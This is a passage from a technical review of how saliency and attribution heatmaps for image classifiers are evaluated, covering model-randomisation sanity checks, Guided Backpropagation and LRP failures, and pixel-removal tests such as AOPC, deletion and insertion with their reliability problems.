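In both cases, bright pixels get large scores and dark ones small scores, whatever the gradients are. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.8 for absolute values and −0.2 for signed values. Adebayo and colleagues did the same with ImageNet photographs and pairs of random vectors. The products stayed similar even when the random vectors changed drastically, because the photograph dominated the products.

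The plain gradient does not contain the input as a factor, but it can still trace the image's edges. The paper demonstrates this with a very small network, which slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image x, passes each response through a ReLU and adds up the results:

$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big)$$

Each pixel away from the border affects nine responses, and a response contributes to the gradient only if its ReLU is on. Let a be 1 where a unit is on and 0 where it is off. Then

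$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

The image therefore affects the gradient only through the on/off pattern of the nine units around each pixel. In an evenly lit area, all nine are on or all nine are off, so the gradient has the same value at every pixel. At an edge, some are on and others off, and the gradient changes.

A single row of pixels is enough to show this. Suppose the row continues unchanged on both sides, and each unit computes twice the pixel on its left, plus its own pixel, minus twice the pixel on its right.

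| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Response | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unit | on | on | on | off | off | on | on | on |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 everywhere except around the step from dark to bright, so the heatmap marks the edge even though the filter is untrained and the network has no task. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers, but they do not prove it.

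"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares heatmaps that barely change when the model is randomised with the output of an edge detector. An edge detector is a standard image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model or training data. Its output looked strikingly similar to the heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Edge detectors often mark the features a viewer expects to matter, such as the outline of a bird, so their output can easily pass for an explanation of the label "bird".

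### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why Guided Backpropagation gives a clean picture of the input even when the network is random. They start with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. Each filter wᵢ looks at each small patch yⱼ of the image, and a weight Vᵢⱼ connects its response to the class score. Up to a scaling factor, the part of the heatmap that comes from patch j is

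$$\sum_i h(V_{ij})\;w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]$$

For the plain gradient, h(V) is simply V. For Guided Backpropagation, h(V) is V when V is positive and zero otherwise.

The indicator keeps only the filters that respond to the patch. Their directions are otherwise random, but each has a positive component along the patch, so averaging many of them cancels the other components and leaves a copy of the patch. Guided Backpropagation gives these filters only positive or zero weights, which preserves the copy. The overlapping patches then reassemble the image. With the plain gradient, positive and negative weights are equally likely, so the copies cancel and leave noise. The choice of class affects the formula only through V, and averaging removes that influence. The tiny network above leaves traces of the image in its plain gradient because adding up the responses amounts to setting every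 V to 1, so the copies don't cancel.

The recovery does not require an unusually large network. Nie and colleagues calculate that at most about a thousand filters are enough to bring the estimation error below 0.1 for 3 × 3 colour patches. Small patches are essential, and in their experiments a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

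A trained network recovers only part of the image, because its convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges. Guided Backpropagation maps therefore depend on training to some extent. To find out which layers matter, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. Once all the convolutional layers had their trained weights, the map looked almost the same whether the final dense layers were trained or random, even though those layers turn the detected patterns into a decision between classes.

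The team also ran a test without altering the trained network. They made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but a user who turned to Guided Backpropagation to explain the "busby" classification would have seen almost the same map as for "panda".

### Backpropagation rules that lose the later layers

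Sixt and colleagues found a related failure in several other methods, including some versions of LRP, the method that a 2015 study based on removal tests had favoured. LRP is a family of rules. One widely used version, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions when it hands scores back from one layer to the one before:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{(h_iw_{ij})^+}{\sum_k(h_kw_{kj})^+}\,R_j$$

The plus sign means that negative values become zero. Each layer therefore multiplies the list of scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long chain of such matrices averages away the differences between starting lists.

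For example, suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 70 per cent of its score to the unit directly below it and 30 per cent to the other. One explanation starts with the whole score on the left unit, (1, 0), and another with the whole score on the right, (0, 1). After one layer the scores are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). After five layers they are (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), so the heatmap hardly depends on where the score started. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the product of the matrices that pass scores down in this way approaches a matrix that turns every starting list of scores into a multiple of the same list. The last layer can then change only the overall scale of the heatmap, and software removes that scale when it normalises the scores for display.

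Negative contributions can prevent this. The LRP rule given earlier for the two-pixel model keeps them, and without its stabilising constant it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks, so it does not have the problem. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input, also avoids the problem because its positive and negative scores influence each other. When the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT had the problem too.

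Their experiments used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. In one test, they fed two unrelated lists of random scores into the later layers and propagated them back towards the input. For every modified rule except DeepLIFT and the gradient-like LRP rule, the two lists became nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction). The mathematical proof covers only some of these methods. The argument for PatternAttribution, which weights inputs by an estimate of the signal in them, is partly empirical, and Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason, which Nie and colleagues describe.

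This failure also occurs in intact networks. On a photograph containing both a cat and a dog, the z⁺ rule gave practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Across 200 ImageNet images, the affected methods gave almost the same map for the correct class as for a random one. The SSIM between the two maps was close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the flaw because most photographs in the standard datasets show only one kind of object, so a map that ignores the class still covers the right object, and because people can blame the network when a map looks odd. They add that the flaw may do little harm in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where low-level features predict the disease and the image contains no evidence for a competing class.

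### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the weight test because of the images used. An MNIST image contains only one digit. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may also respond mostly to it, so a faithful method could give similar maps for both. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of the problem because many show a single object near the centre.

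In causal terms, the task is a confounder, a common cause that can distort a comparison. It determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over several tasks t that could have produced the same image:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big]\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here S is the heatmap, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test is the special case with only the natural task.

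They then built tasks for which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one, they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. A third task paired two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In the examples they show, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps both highlighted the right object and differed visibly from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other, and that it may be too weak to separate existing methods.

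This is good evidence against the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model altogether, but the method may still ignore the later layers. A network that needs only the espresso can learn to filter out the baboon in its convolutional layers, and according to Nie and colleagues, those layers do affect the map. The panda experiment is a harder test because the decision changes while the image and the weights stay almost or exactly the same.

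### Why random scores do so well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. Five of the six researchers had also helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the question, but their main argument is mathematical and easy to check. For a patch of two heatmaps A and B, SSIM is

$$\frac{c_1+2\,m_A\,m_B}{c_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\times\frac{c_2+2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c_2+\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)}$$

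Here m_A and m_B are the means of the two patches, var and cov are variance and covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. If the two maps are unrelated, the covariance is about zero and the expression is small. An attribution method that returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score on the test, even though its output would contain no information about the model.

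Randomisation tests favour noisy methods. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of the change in a gradient map after randomisation may come from that noise rather than from the method's sensitivity to the weights, and the tests cannot separate the two.

Randomising from the top down also leaves more of the network's behaviour intact than one might expect. Binder and colleagues give three reasons:

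- If the lower layers do not respond to part of an image, such as the flat surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either. A faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.
- Many networks, including ResNets, have skip connections that carry activity past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated significantly with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.
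- Strongly active units tend to dominate the next layer whatever its weights are. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, their theorem puts the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a randomly weighted unit at about 3 per cent at most.

The team also found that a removal test reversed the ranking. They replaced each image's 30 highest-scored patches with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The two results may be compatible, because if a photograph contains only one object, a map that ignores the class still marks that object, and blurring it lowers the prediction score.

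Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when changed weights alter the model's behaviour. They advise using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, and not treating a larger change as a sign of a better method. This advice seems right. Their argument explains why a good method's maps may stay somewhat similar after randomisation, but it does not justify a method that gives the same map for "cat" and "dog" in an intact network.

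### Two repaired versions

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the weight test to fix its problems. One of them, Smooth MPRT (Model Parameter Randomisation Test), adds noise to the input many times and averages the resulting maps before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also randomises from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers no longer pass their patterns upwards. Averaging over 50 noisy copies raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods most, as one would expect if noise had been making these methods look better on the test. The largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for only a small part of the differences.

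Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and calculates the entropy ξ, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many bins. The result is the relative increase after every weight has become random:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\text{random model})-\xi(\text{trained model})}{\xi(\text{trained model})}$$

The reasoning is that a random network's output is more disordered, so a faithful map should become more disordered too. Random attribution scores no longer get the best result automatically, because their entropy starts high and has little room to rise. However, a map could change completely while its entropy stayed the same, and it would then score zero. Hedström and colleagues also warn that the result may depend on the number of bins and the size of the object in the image.

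The new version changed the rankings considerably and placed Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method did best on every network and dataset. In some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below random scores, although by small margins.

To check the tests, the team measured whether each one's results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 combinations of network, dataset and attribution methods. One of the new versions scored highest in all 16, but often by less than the variation between runs, and no score exceeded 0.74. The new versions are a small improvement, and a ranking from any of the three tests is still weak evidence.

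The heatmaps from every attribution method in the study changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass if the test is scored as yes or no, including Guided Backpropagation, the best-known failure in the original study. The earlier finding still holds for the top layers, so a report of a pass or failure needs to state which weights the researchers randomised.

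### What a pass establishes

Mucsányi and colleagues describe the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive attribution method should satisfy. Researchers soon began to present passing it as a reason to use a method, as the title *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) illustrates. But random scores pass without using the model. A program that computed the gradient correctly and then shifted the map 50 pixels to the left would also pass, because its output would depend on the same weights as the gradient, yet it would highlight the wrong part of the picture.

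A failure is more informative, provided that the randomisation changed the model's behaviour on that image, because it rules out uses of the map that depend on whatever the researchers randomised. A map that ignores the final layers cannot explain why the network chose one class over another, though it may still show which patterns the earlier layers detect. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues for a similar reading, in which such maps represent the input information that the network used and do not score the pixels. It also notes that the methods that produce them have helped to detect spurious cues. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed failure on these tests as the typical weakness of methods that modify backpropagation rules, with Guided Backpropagation as their example.

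## Removing pixels from a trained model: the procedure and what its score measures

Unlike randomisation tests, which change the model, a removal test changes only the image. It replaces the parts that the heatmap scores highest and measures how far the class score falls. If the heatmap marks what the model uses, the score should fall quickly.

### The procedure

The usual version comes from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, who extended an earlier test that flipped black-and-white pixels. For each image, it works as follows:

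1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked region with a replacement value, such as black, grey, random noise or a blurred copy. (Many papers call this the "baseline".)
3. Run the unchanged model on the altered image and record the class score.
4. Do the same with the next region, leaving the earlier ones replaced, until L regions are gone.

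Samek and colleagues call this order "most relevant first". They summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the class score:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big]\Big\rangle$$

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, f is the class score, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all test images. A larger AOPC means that the class score falls faster.

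Suppose a two-pixel model computes f = 2a + 4b, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, and removing a pixel sets it to black (0). Removing b first lowers the output from 4.2 to 1.8, and then removing a lowers it to 0. The drops from the original output are 0, 2.4 and 4.2, and the AOPC is their average, 2.2. Removing a first gives an AOPC of 2.0, so a heatmap that ranks b higher scores better. It would score worse if removal set pixels to mid-grey (0.5) instead.

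The test uses only the order of the scores. Three regions get the same AOPC whether their scores are 100, 2 and 1 or 3, 2 and 1. A good result therefore doesn't show whether a region with twice the score matters twice as much, though many people would read the colours of a heatmap that way.

Researchers can also remove the least relevant regions first. If the heatmap is good, the class score should then stay high for as long as possible. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) uses this order in its comparison. It cites experiments by Srinivas and Fleuret in which random scores did about as well as real attribution methods when the highest-scored pixels were removed first, which suggests that the output changed more because the image was damaged than because the right pixels were gone. Removing the most relevant regions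 first penalises a heatmap that ranks unimportant regions near the top, while the reverse order penalises one that ranks important regions near the bottom.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two scores that have become standard for image models. For the deletion score, a program blackens pixels in order of relevance until the whole image is black. For the insertion score, it starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the class probability, or roughly its average over N steps:

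$$\mathrm{del}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x_{\mathrm{del}}^{(k)}\big),\qquad \mathrm{ins}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x_{\mathrm{ins}}^{(k)}\big)$$

A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Deletion is closely related to AOPC, because the average class score during deletion plus the AOPC equals the class score of the intact image. Insertion resembles the reverse of removing the least relevant pixels first, because an image that contains only its most relevant 10 per cent of pixels has lost the least relevant 90 per cent.

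Petsiuk and colleagues use black for the deletion score and blur for the insertion score. Pixels restored onto a plain background can form a misleading shape, so an oval area, for example, may be classified as a balloon. A blurred background has fewer sharp edges, and it gave every method a higher insertion score. Blur works badly for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. These practical reasons are sensible, but they concern how strongly the classifier reacts and do not show that the model processes a black or blurred region as if nothing were there.

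Both scores are still widely used. *PhaseWin* (2026), which proposes a faster way to search for important regions, uses faithfulness as its main criterion and measures it primarily with insertion and deletion.

### A comparison that both checks supported

Samek and colleagues used their test to compare three kinds of heatmap. The first showed the size of the gradient at each pixel. The second came from deconvolution, a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation that sends a signal back from the class score and sets negative values to zero on the way. The third came from three versions of LRP, a method all five researchers had helped to develop.

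The researchers tested 5,040 photographs each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. One network classified the ImageNet photographs, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. The researchers replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels in each photograph, 15.7 per cent of its area, with uniform random noise. They repeated this ten times with fresh noise. As a control, they also replaced regions in random order.

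LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution. The gradient came last, and on SUN397 it did worse than the random order. The same network had produced clearly better gradient heatmaps on MIT Places, at least for the first regions removed. Samek and colleagues suggest that SUN397 photographs differ from the network's training images, so the gradient describes small variations of the class score for inputs on which the network was never trained to give sensible output. This explanation is plausible, since the network and the procedure were the same for both datasets, but they did not test it separately.

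The gradient was also at a disadvantage because it measures a rate of change, whereas the test replaces whole regions with noise. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that gradient heatmaps address "a slightly different problem". Since one of the LRP versions is nearly the same as gradient times input, part of LRP's lead may have little to do with how it passes scores back through the network.

Samek and colleagues then looked at the heatmaps for the first eight photographs in each dataset and found that the numbers were "in line with the subjective impressions". The LRP heatmaps were less noisy and marked fewer areas. Their image files were also smaller, averaging 154 kilobytes on SUN397 compared with 183 for the gradient heatmaps. The researchers treated this simplicity as a further sign of quality, but a plain blob in the centre of the picture would make an even smaller file.

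LRP had done best on both traditional checks, but Sixt and colleagues later found that several LRP rules give almost the same heatmap for any class. Samek and colleagues were unlikely to notice this in their comparison because they computed every heatmap for the predicted class. Agreement between the two checks is weaker evidence than it seems, because a heatmap can do well on both just by marking the main object.

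AOPC also depends on the network. Samek and colleagues measured it at several stages of training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that it rose with the network's accuracy. They saw this as a possible way to judge a network without labels. But because AOPC scores from different networks are not comparable, attribution methods have to be ranked on the same network.

### When two regions do the same job

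The test has a further difficulty even if the altered images cause no trouble at all. Consider the model

$$f=\max(a,b)+0.1\,c$$

at a = b = c = 1, where the output is 1.1. Removal sets a pixel to 0. The pixels a and b are redundant, as the two wheels of a bicycle might be for a network that needs to see only one. Removing a alone changes nothing, and neither does removing b alone. Removing c lowers the output by 0.1. Occlusion, which removes one pixel at a time, therefore gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.1 and ranks c first, although a and b together account for ten times as much of the output. Shapley values give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, because whichever of a and b arrives first adds 1.

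| Order | Output as pixels are removed | AOPC | Output as pixels are added back in the same order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1.1, 1.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.525 | 0, 1, 1, 1.1 | 0.775 |
| c, a, b | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.325 | 0, 0.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.575 |
| a, c, b | 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 0 | 0.300 | 0, 1, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.800 |

The order a, b, c has the highest AOPC, because the second step removes the last working copy. The order c, a, b, which follows the occlusion scores, gets only 0.325, which is below the average of 0.383 for a random order. Each occlusion score correctly measures the effect of removing one pixel on its own, but the scores leave out what happens when several pixels are removed together.

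The order a, c, b in the last row has the lowest AOPC of all, yet it does best when the pixels are added back. Reproducing the output with few pixels requires one of the redundant pair and then c, while destroying it requires removing both of the pair. A heatmap gives only one ranking, and no ranking here is best for both purposes.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives a condition under which one ranking is best at every step of a curve. For every n, the best set of n pixels must be contained in the best set of n + 1. The example meets this condition for the pixels to keep, since {a} is contained in {a, c}, but not for the pixels to remove, since the most damaging single pixel is c and the most damaging pair is {a, b}. Møller and colleagues call the condition "arguably unrealistic for many real world models" and point out that anyone who draws a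 single heatmap of graded importance has already assumed it.

Photographs are highly redundant. Khakzar and colleagues note that an object is still easy to identify when a single pixel is missing, and that nobody can test every possible group of pixels. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds the same weakness in word deletion, masking of the top pixels, and deletion and insertion, all of which it treats as variations on one test that assumes separable inputs. Samek and colleagues remove regions cumulatively, which captures some joint effects, but only for groups of regions that are adjacent in the ranking.

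### When the altered image is strange to the model

Partway through a removal test, the classifier receives photographs with blacked-out patches or squares of noise, which may look like nothing in its training data. This difference between training and test inputs is called distribution shift. As with the boat classifier and the grey water, the class score may fall because the model has lost evidence or because it handles unfamiliar images badly.

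*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows how large the second effect can be. VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, labels a photograph of a bird "ptarmigan" with a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with random values lowered the probability to 0.19, and doing the same to part of the background lowered it to 0.16. By this measure, the background would be slightly more important than the bird. Yi and colleagues attribute the fall to the unfamiliarity of the altered image. In support, they trained a second network to fill the gap with plausible pixels, and when it filled the gap in the background, the probability barely changed.

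Realistic filling reduces the distribution shift, but it also changes what the score measures. The filling network predicts a missing patch from its surroundings, so the class score falls only if the patch held something that could not be predicted from them. Yi and colleagues say that a patch scores highly when it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict. A classifier might rely heavily on a patch of feathers, but the patch would get a low score if the filling network could redraw it from the feathers around it.

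Distribution shift does not cancel out when researchers compare two attribution methods by removing the same number of pixels for each, because the methods remove different patterns. Grad-CAM marks one or two compact areas, while Integrated Gradients tends to mark scattered pixels, and replacing those covers the photograph in specks. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) warns that removing pixels creates fine-grained patterns of this kind, which can make a sensible heatmap hard to tell from a random one.

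Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, report results that fit this account. They tested 3,000 ImageNet photographs on VGG-16, with the same constant replacement value for both scores:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.039 | 0.098 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.075 | 0.339 |
| Gradient | 0.076 | 0.210 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.453 |
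| RISE | 0.103 | 0.431 |

Integrated Gradients has the best deletion score and by far the worst insertion score. A likely reason is that scattered changes disrupt a photograph quickly, while scattered pixels on a blank background do not form a recognizable image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a similar trade-off when it varies how finely its own method divides the image, with sharper heatmaps doing better on deletion and more spread-out ones on insertion. It recommends deletion because that test starts from the real photograph and stays close to it for the first steps, whereas insertion starts from an image far from any real photograph. That is a good argument for the first few steps of deletion, but the standard score also includes all the later ones, when most of the photograph is gone.

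A removal test shows how the model responds to one specified intervention. For example, it can show that blackening a given region lowers the probability of "boat" from 0.9 to 0.3. Sometimes this is the information one needs. Suppose a hospital plans to cover the tags in the corners of its X-rays with black rectangles. A test that blackens the tags shows how the model will treat those X-rays. Distribution shift is not an objection here, because the model will process exactly these images in use.

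A drop in the model's score when a black rectangle covers the tag does not by itself show that the model relied on the tag in the original X-ray. Petsiuk and colleagues call deletion and insertion "causal metrics", which is fair in that the alteration causes the drop. But the alteration both removes the tag and adds a black rectangle, and either could be responsible. Placing a rectangle of the same size over an empty corner would be a useful control, although it could not settle the matter if the model reacts differently to rectangles in different places.

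### Methods graded on their own objective

RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in the same paper as deletion and insertion, has the same advantage in a removal test as the masking method in Sakib and colleagues' segmentation benchmark, because it too computes its scores by hiding parts of the image. It makes several thousand copies of the image and darkens random areas in each. A pixel's score is the average class probability over the copies in which the pixel stayed visible:

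$$R_i=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x\odot M)\,\big|\,M_i=1\big]$$

M is a random mask with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for dark ones, and ⊙ multiplies the mask and the image pixel by pixel. The insertion score likewise measures the class probability when the highest-ranked pixels are visible. In the original comparison on ResNet-50, RISE had the best deletion score, 0.108 against 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and the best insertion score, 0.727 against 0.677. This result shows that RISE is good at finding pixels whose presence raises the class probability of a partly hidden image. The result is weak evidence about intact images, because the method and the test make the same assumption about what hiding a pixel means.

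Newer methods go further and train on the scores themselves. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, describe a network called AHA that takes in a photograph and a class and outputs a heatmap. During training, the heatmap determines which regions to hide from the classifier under study, and AHA adjusts its weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\mathrm{del}}\cdot\mathrm{del}-\lambda_{\mathrm{ins}}\cdot\mathrm{ins}$$

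where the two λs set how much each score counts. Sorting regions into a strict order would block this kind of training, because a small change in the attribution scores usually leaves the order as it was and gives the network nothing to learn from. AHA therefore uses a soft version of sorting in which a region can be partly hidden. It can also take a few more training steps on the test photograph itself before it returns the heatmap.

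With three such steps, AHA beat all eight other methods on both scores for ViT-B/16, a classifier that processes images as a grid of patches. It scored 0.122 on deletion and 0.649 on insertion, compared with 0.142 and 0.638 for TIS, which also works by hiding parts of the image. Without the extra steps, AHA still had the best deletion score but scored below TIS on insertion, at 0.611.

Møller and colleagues trained a similar network, Ra-NEM, on the same kind of objective. Its insertion score minus its deletion score, averaged over four classifiers, was 0.494, the highest of nine methods, although it ranked fifth on VGG-16. They argue that optimising these curves directly is a principled way to get good heatmaps if one accepts that the curves measure a desirable property. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on that condition, so a high score cannot serve as evidence that the curves measure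 faithfulness.

Zhang and McMillan tested this condition by building EQO, a method that optimises insertion for each photograph. It searches for five nested masks that keep between 10 and 90 per cent of the image and raise the class score as far as possible, then averages them into a heatmap. EQO reached an insertion score of 0.729 on VGG-16, far above every method in the table, but its heatmaps were fragmented and its deletion score of 0.185 was the worst in the comparison. When Zhang and McMillan gave EQO completely black images, its masks still made the classifiers output whichever class the researchers requested in 92.8 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the network. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the optimiser must have created the evidence through the masking.

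They also checked whether the classifier recognised the partly restored photographs in the same way as the intact ones. For each photograph, they found channels (the pattern grids in a convolutional layer) that supported the original prediction and switched them off one by one until the class probability halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. Ordinary methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE kept 36 to 46 per cent of their insertion score. EQO kept 79 per cent on VGG-16 and 82 per cent on ResNet-50, so the classifier was recognising EQO's partly restored photographs largely through other channels.

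This second check also has limits. Switching off channels is a removal test inside the network, and Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that it can create unnatural internal states. An equivalent check on a patch-based classifier did not distinguish EQO from two ordinary methods. The black-image result is harder to dismiss, and it held for all six networks they tried.

EQO shows that a method can get a very high insertion score in the wrong way, but not that AHA or Ra-NEM does. Schinagl and colleagues took precautions against this. During training, AHA ranks blocks of at least 8 by 8 pixels, varies the grid at random and is penalized for isolated peaks. Schinagl and colleagues also describe deletion and insertion as proxies with known shortcomings and report further tests. AHA did well on two of these, but both are also removal tests. A third measures overlap with the object's outline, which is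 a test of plausibility.

Their most independent evidence comes from a classifier they retrained with a white circle in every photograph of sunglasses, so they knew which cue it had learned. AHA had trained on the original classifier, and at first it marked ordinary features of the class. Over the next few training steps on the test photograph with the retrained classifier, its heatmap moved to the circle.

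## How test settings change which method wins a removal test

Anyone who runs a removal test has to choose the replacement value, the removal order, the size of the regions and how much of the image to remove. If a paper reports only one combination of these settings, readers can't tell whether another would have produced a different winner. Several teams have therefore tested how these settings affect the results.

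### Reliability measures borrowed from psychology

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, asked whether removal tests give consistent results. A test with inconsistent results cannot be measuring faithfulness well, although consistency does not prove that a test measures faithfulness. The team adapted three measures that psychologists use to check the consistency of questionnaires, treating each image as a rater who scores several attribution methods.

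- **Inter-rater reliability** is high if the methods come out in the same order on every image.
- **Inter-method reliability** is high if the images that give one method a good score also give the other methods good scores.
- **Internal consistency** is high if two tests that are supposed to measure the same thing agree about one method's heatmaps.

The usual statistic for inter-rater reliability is Krippendorff's alpha:

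$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the disagreement between the images' rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random rankings give about 0. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

The team trained one network on CIFAR-10 and computed heatmaps for all 10,000 test images using the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. They used an edge detector to produce a control map. They removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels in both orders and filled the gaps with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. They also replaced single pixels and correlated each pixel's attribution score with the resulting drop in the output.

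The best-performing method depended on the order of removal and the replacement colour. When the team removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input did best if the average colour replaced them, and DeepSHAP did best with random colours. Removing the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition at the top and gradient times input last.

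The rankings also varied from image to image. For the four attribution methods, without the edge detector, alpha was:

| Test | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most relevant pixels removed | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 100 least relevant pixels removed | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels replaced | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, mainly because its own rank was more predictable than those of the real methods.

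Internal consistency was low too. The correlation between the single-pixel test and the most-relevant-first test ranged from 0.00 to 0.34 across the four methods. The two removal orders correlated at up to 0.77, but this is not evidence of consistency. A large drop in the output is good in one order and bad in the other, so a positive correlation means that a method did well on one test for the same images on which it did badly on the other, probably because some images are easier to disrupt.

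Tomsett and colleagues suggest why the edge detector did well in the test even though its map contains no information about the network. The edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting those areas with the average colour removes little that the network could use. But painting all the pixels along an edge with one colour still leaves an edge, with different contrast.

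The average ranking can still be right when alpha is low, and with 10,000 images the averages were very precise. But the average is a poor guide to which method is best for a single image, which is what someone acting on one heatmap needs to know. Different methods may also be more faithful on different images, in which case the test results should differ between images. The study covers one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that removal tests can be unreliable, not that they always are.

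### Other scores and other datasets

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, extended this work to 14 attribution methods and eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Besides deletion and insertion, they included tests that remove whole segments of an image, tests that remove random groups of pixels, and a test of whether the heatmap marks a patch pasted in to fool the classifier. Most pairs of tests correlated weakly.

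The results also differed between datasets. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's heatmaps over several reference inputs, which takes more computation than DeepLIFT alone. The extra computation seemed worthwhile on ImageNet, where DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of images by most measures. But on handwritten digits, DeepLIFT won on most images by almost every measure. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that developers should compare methods on their own data.

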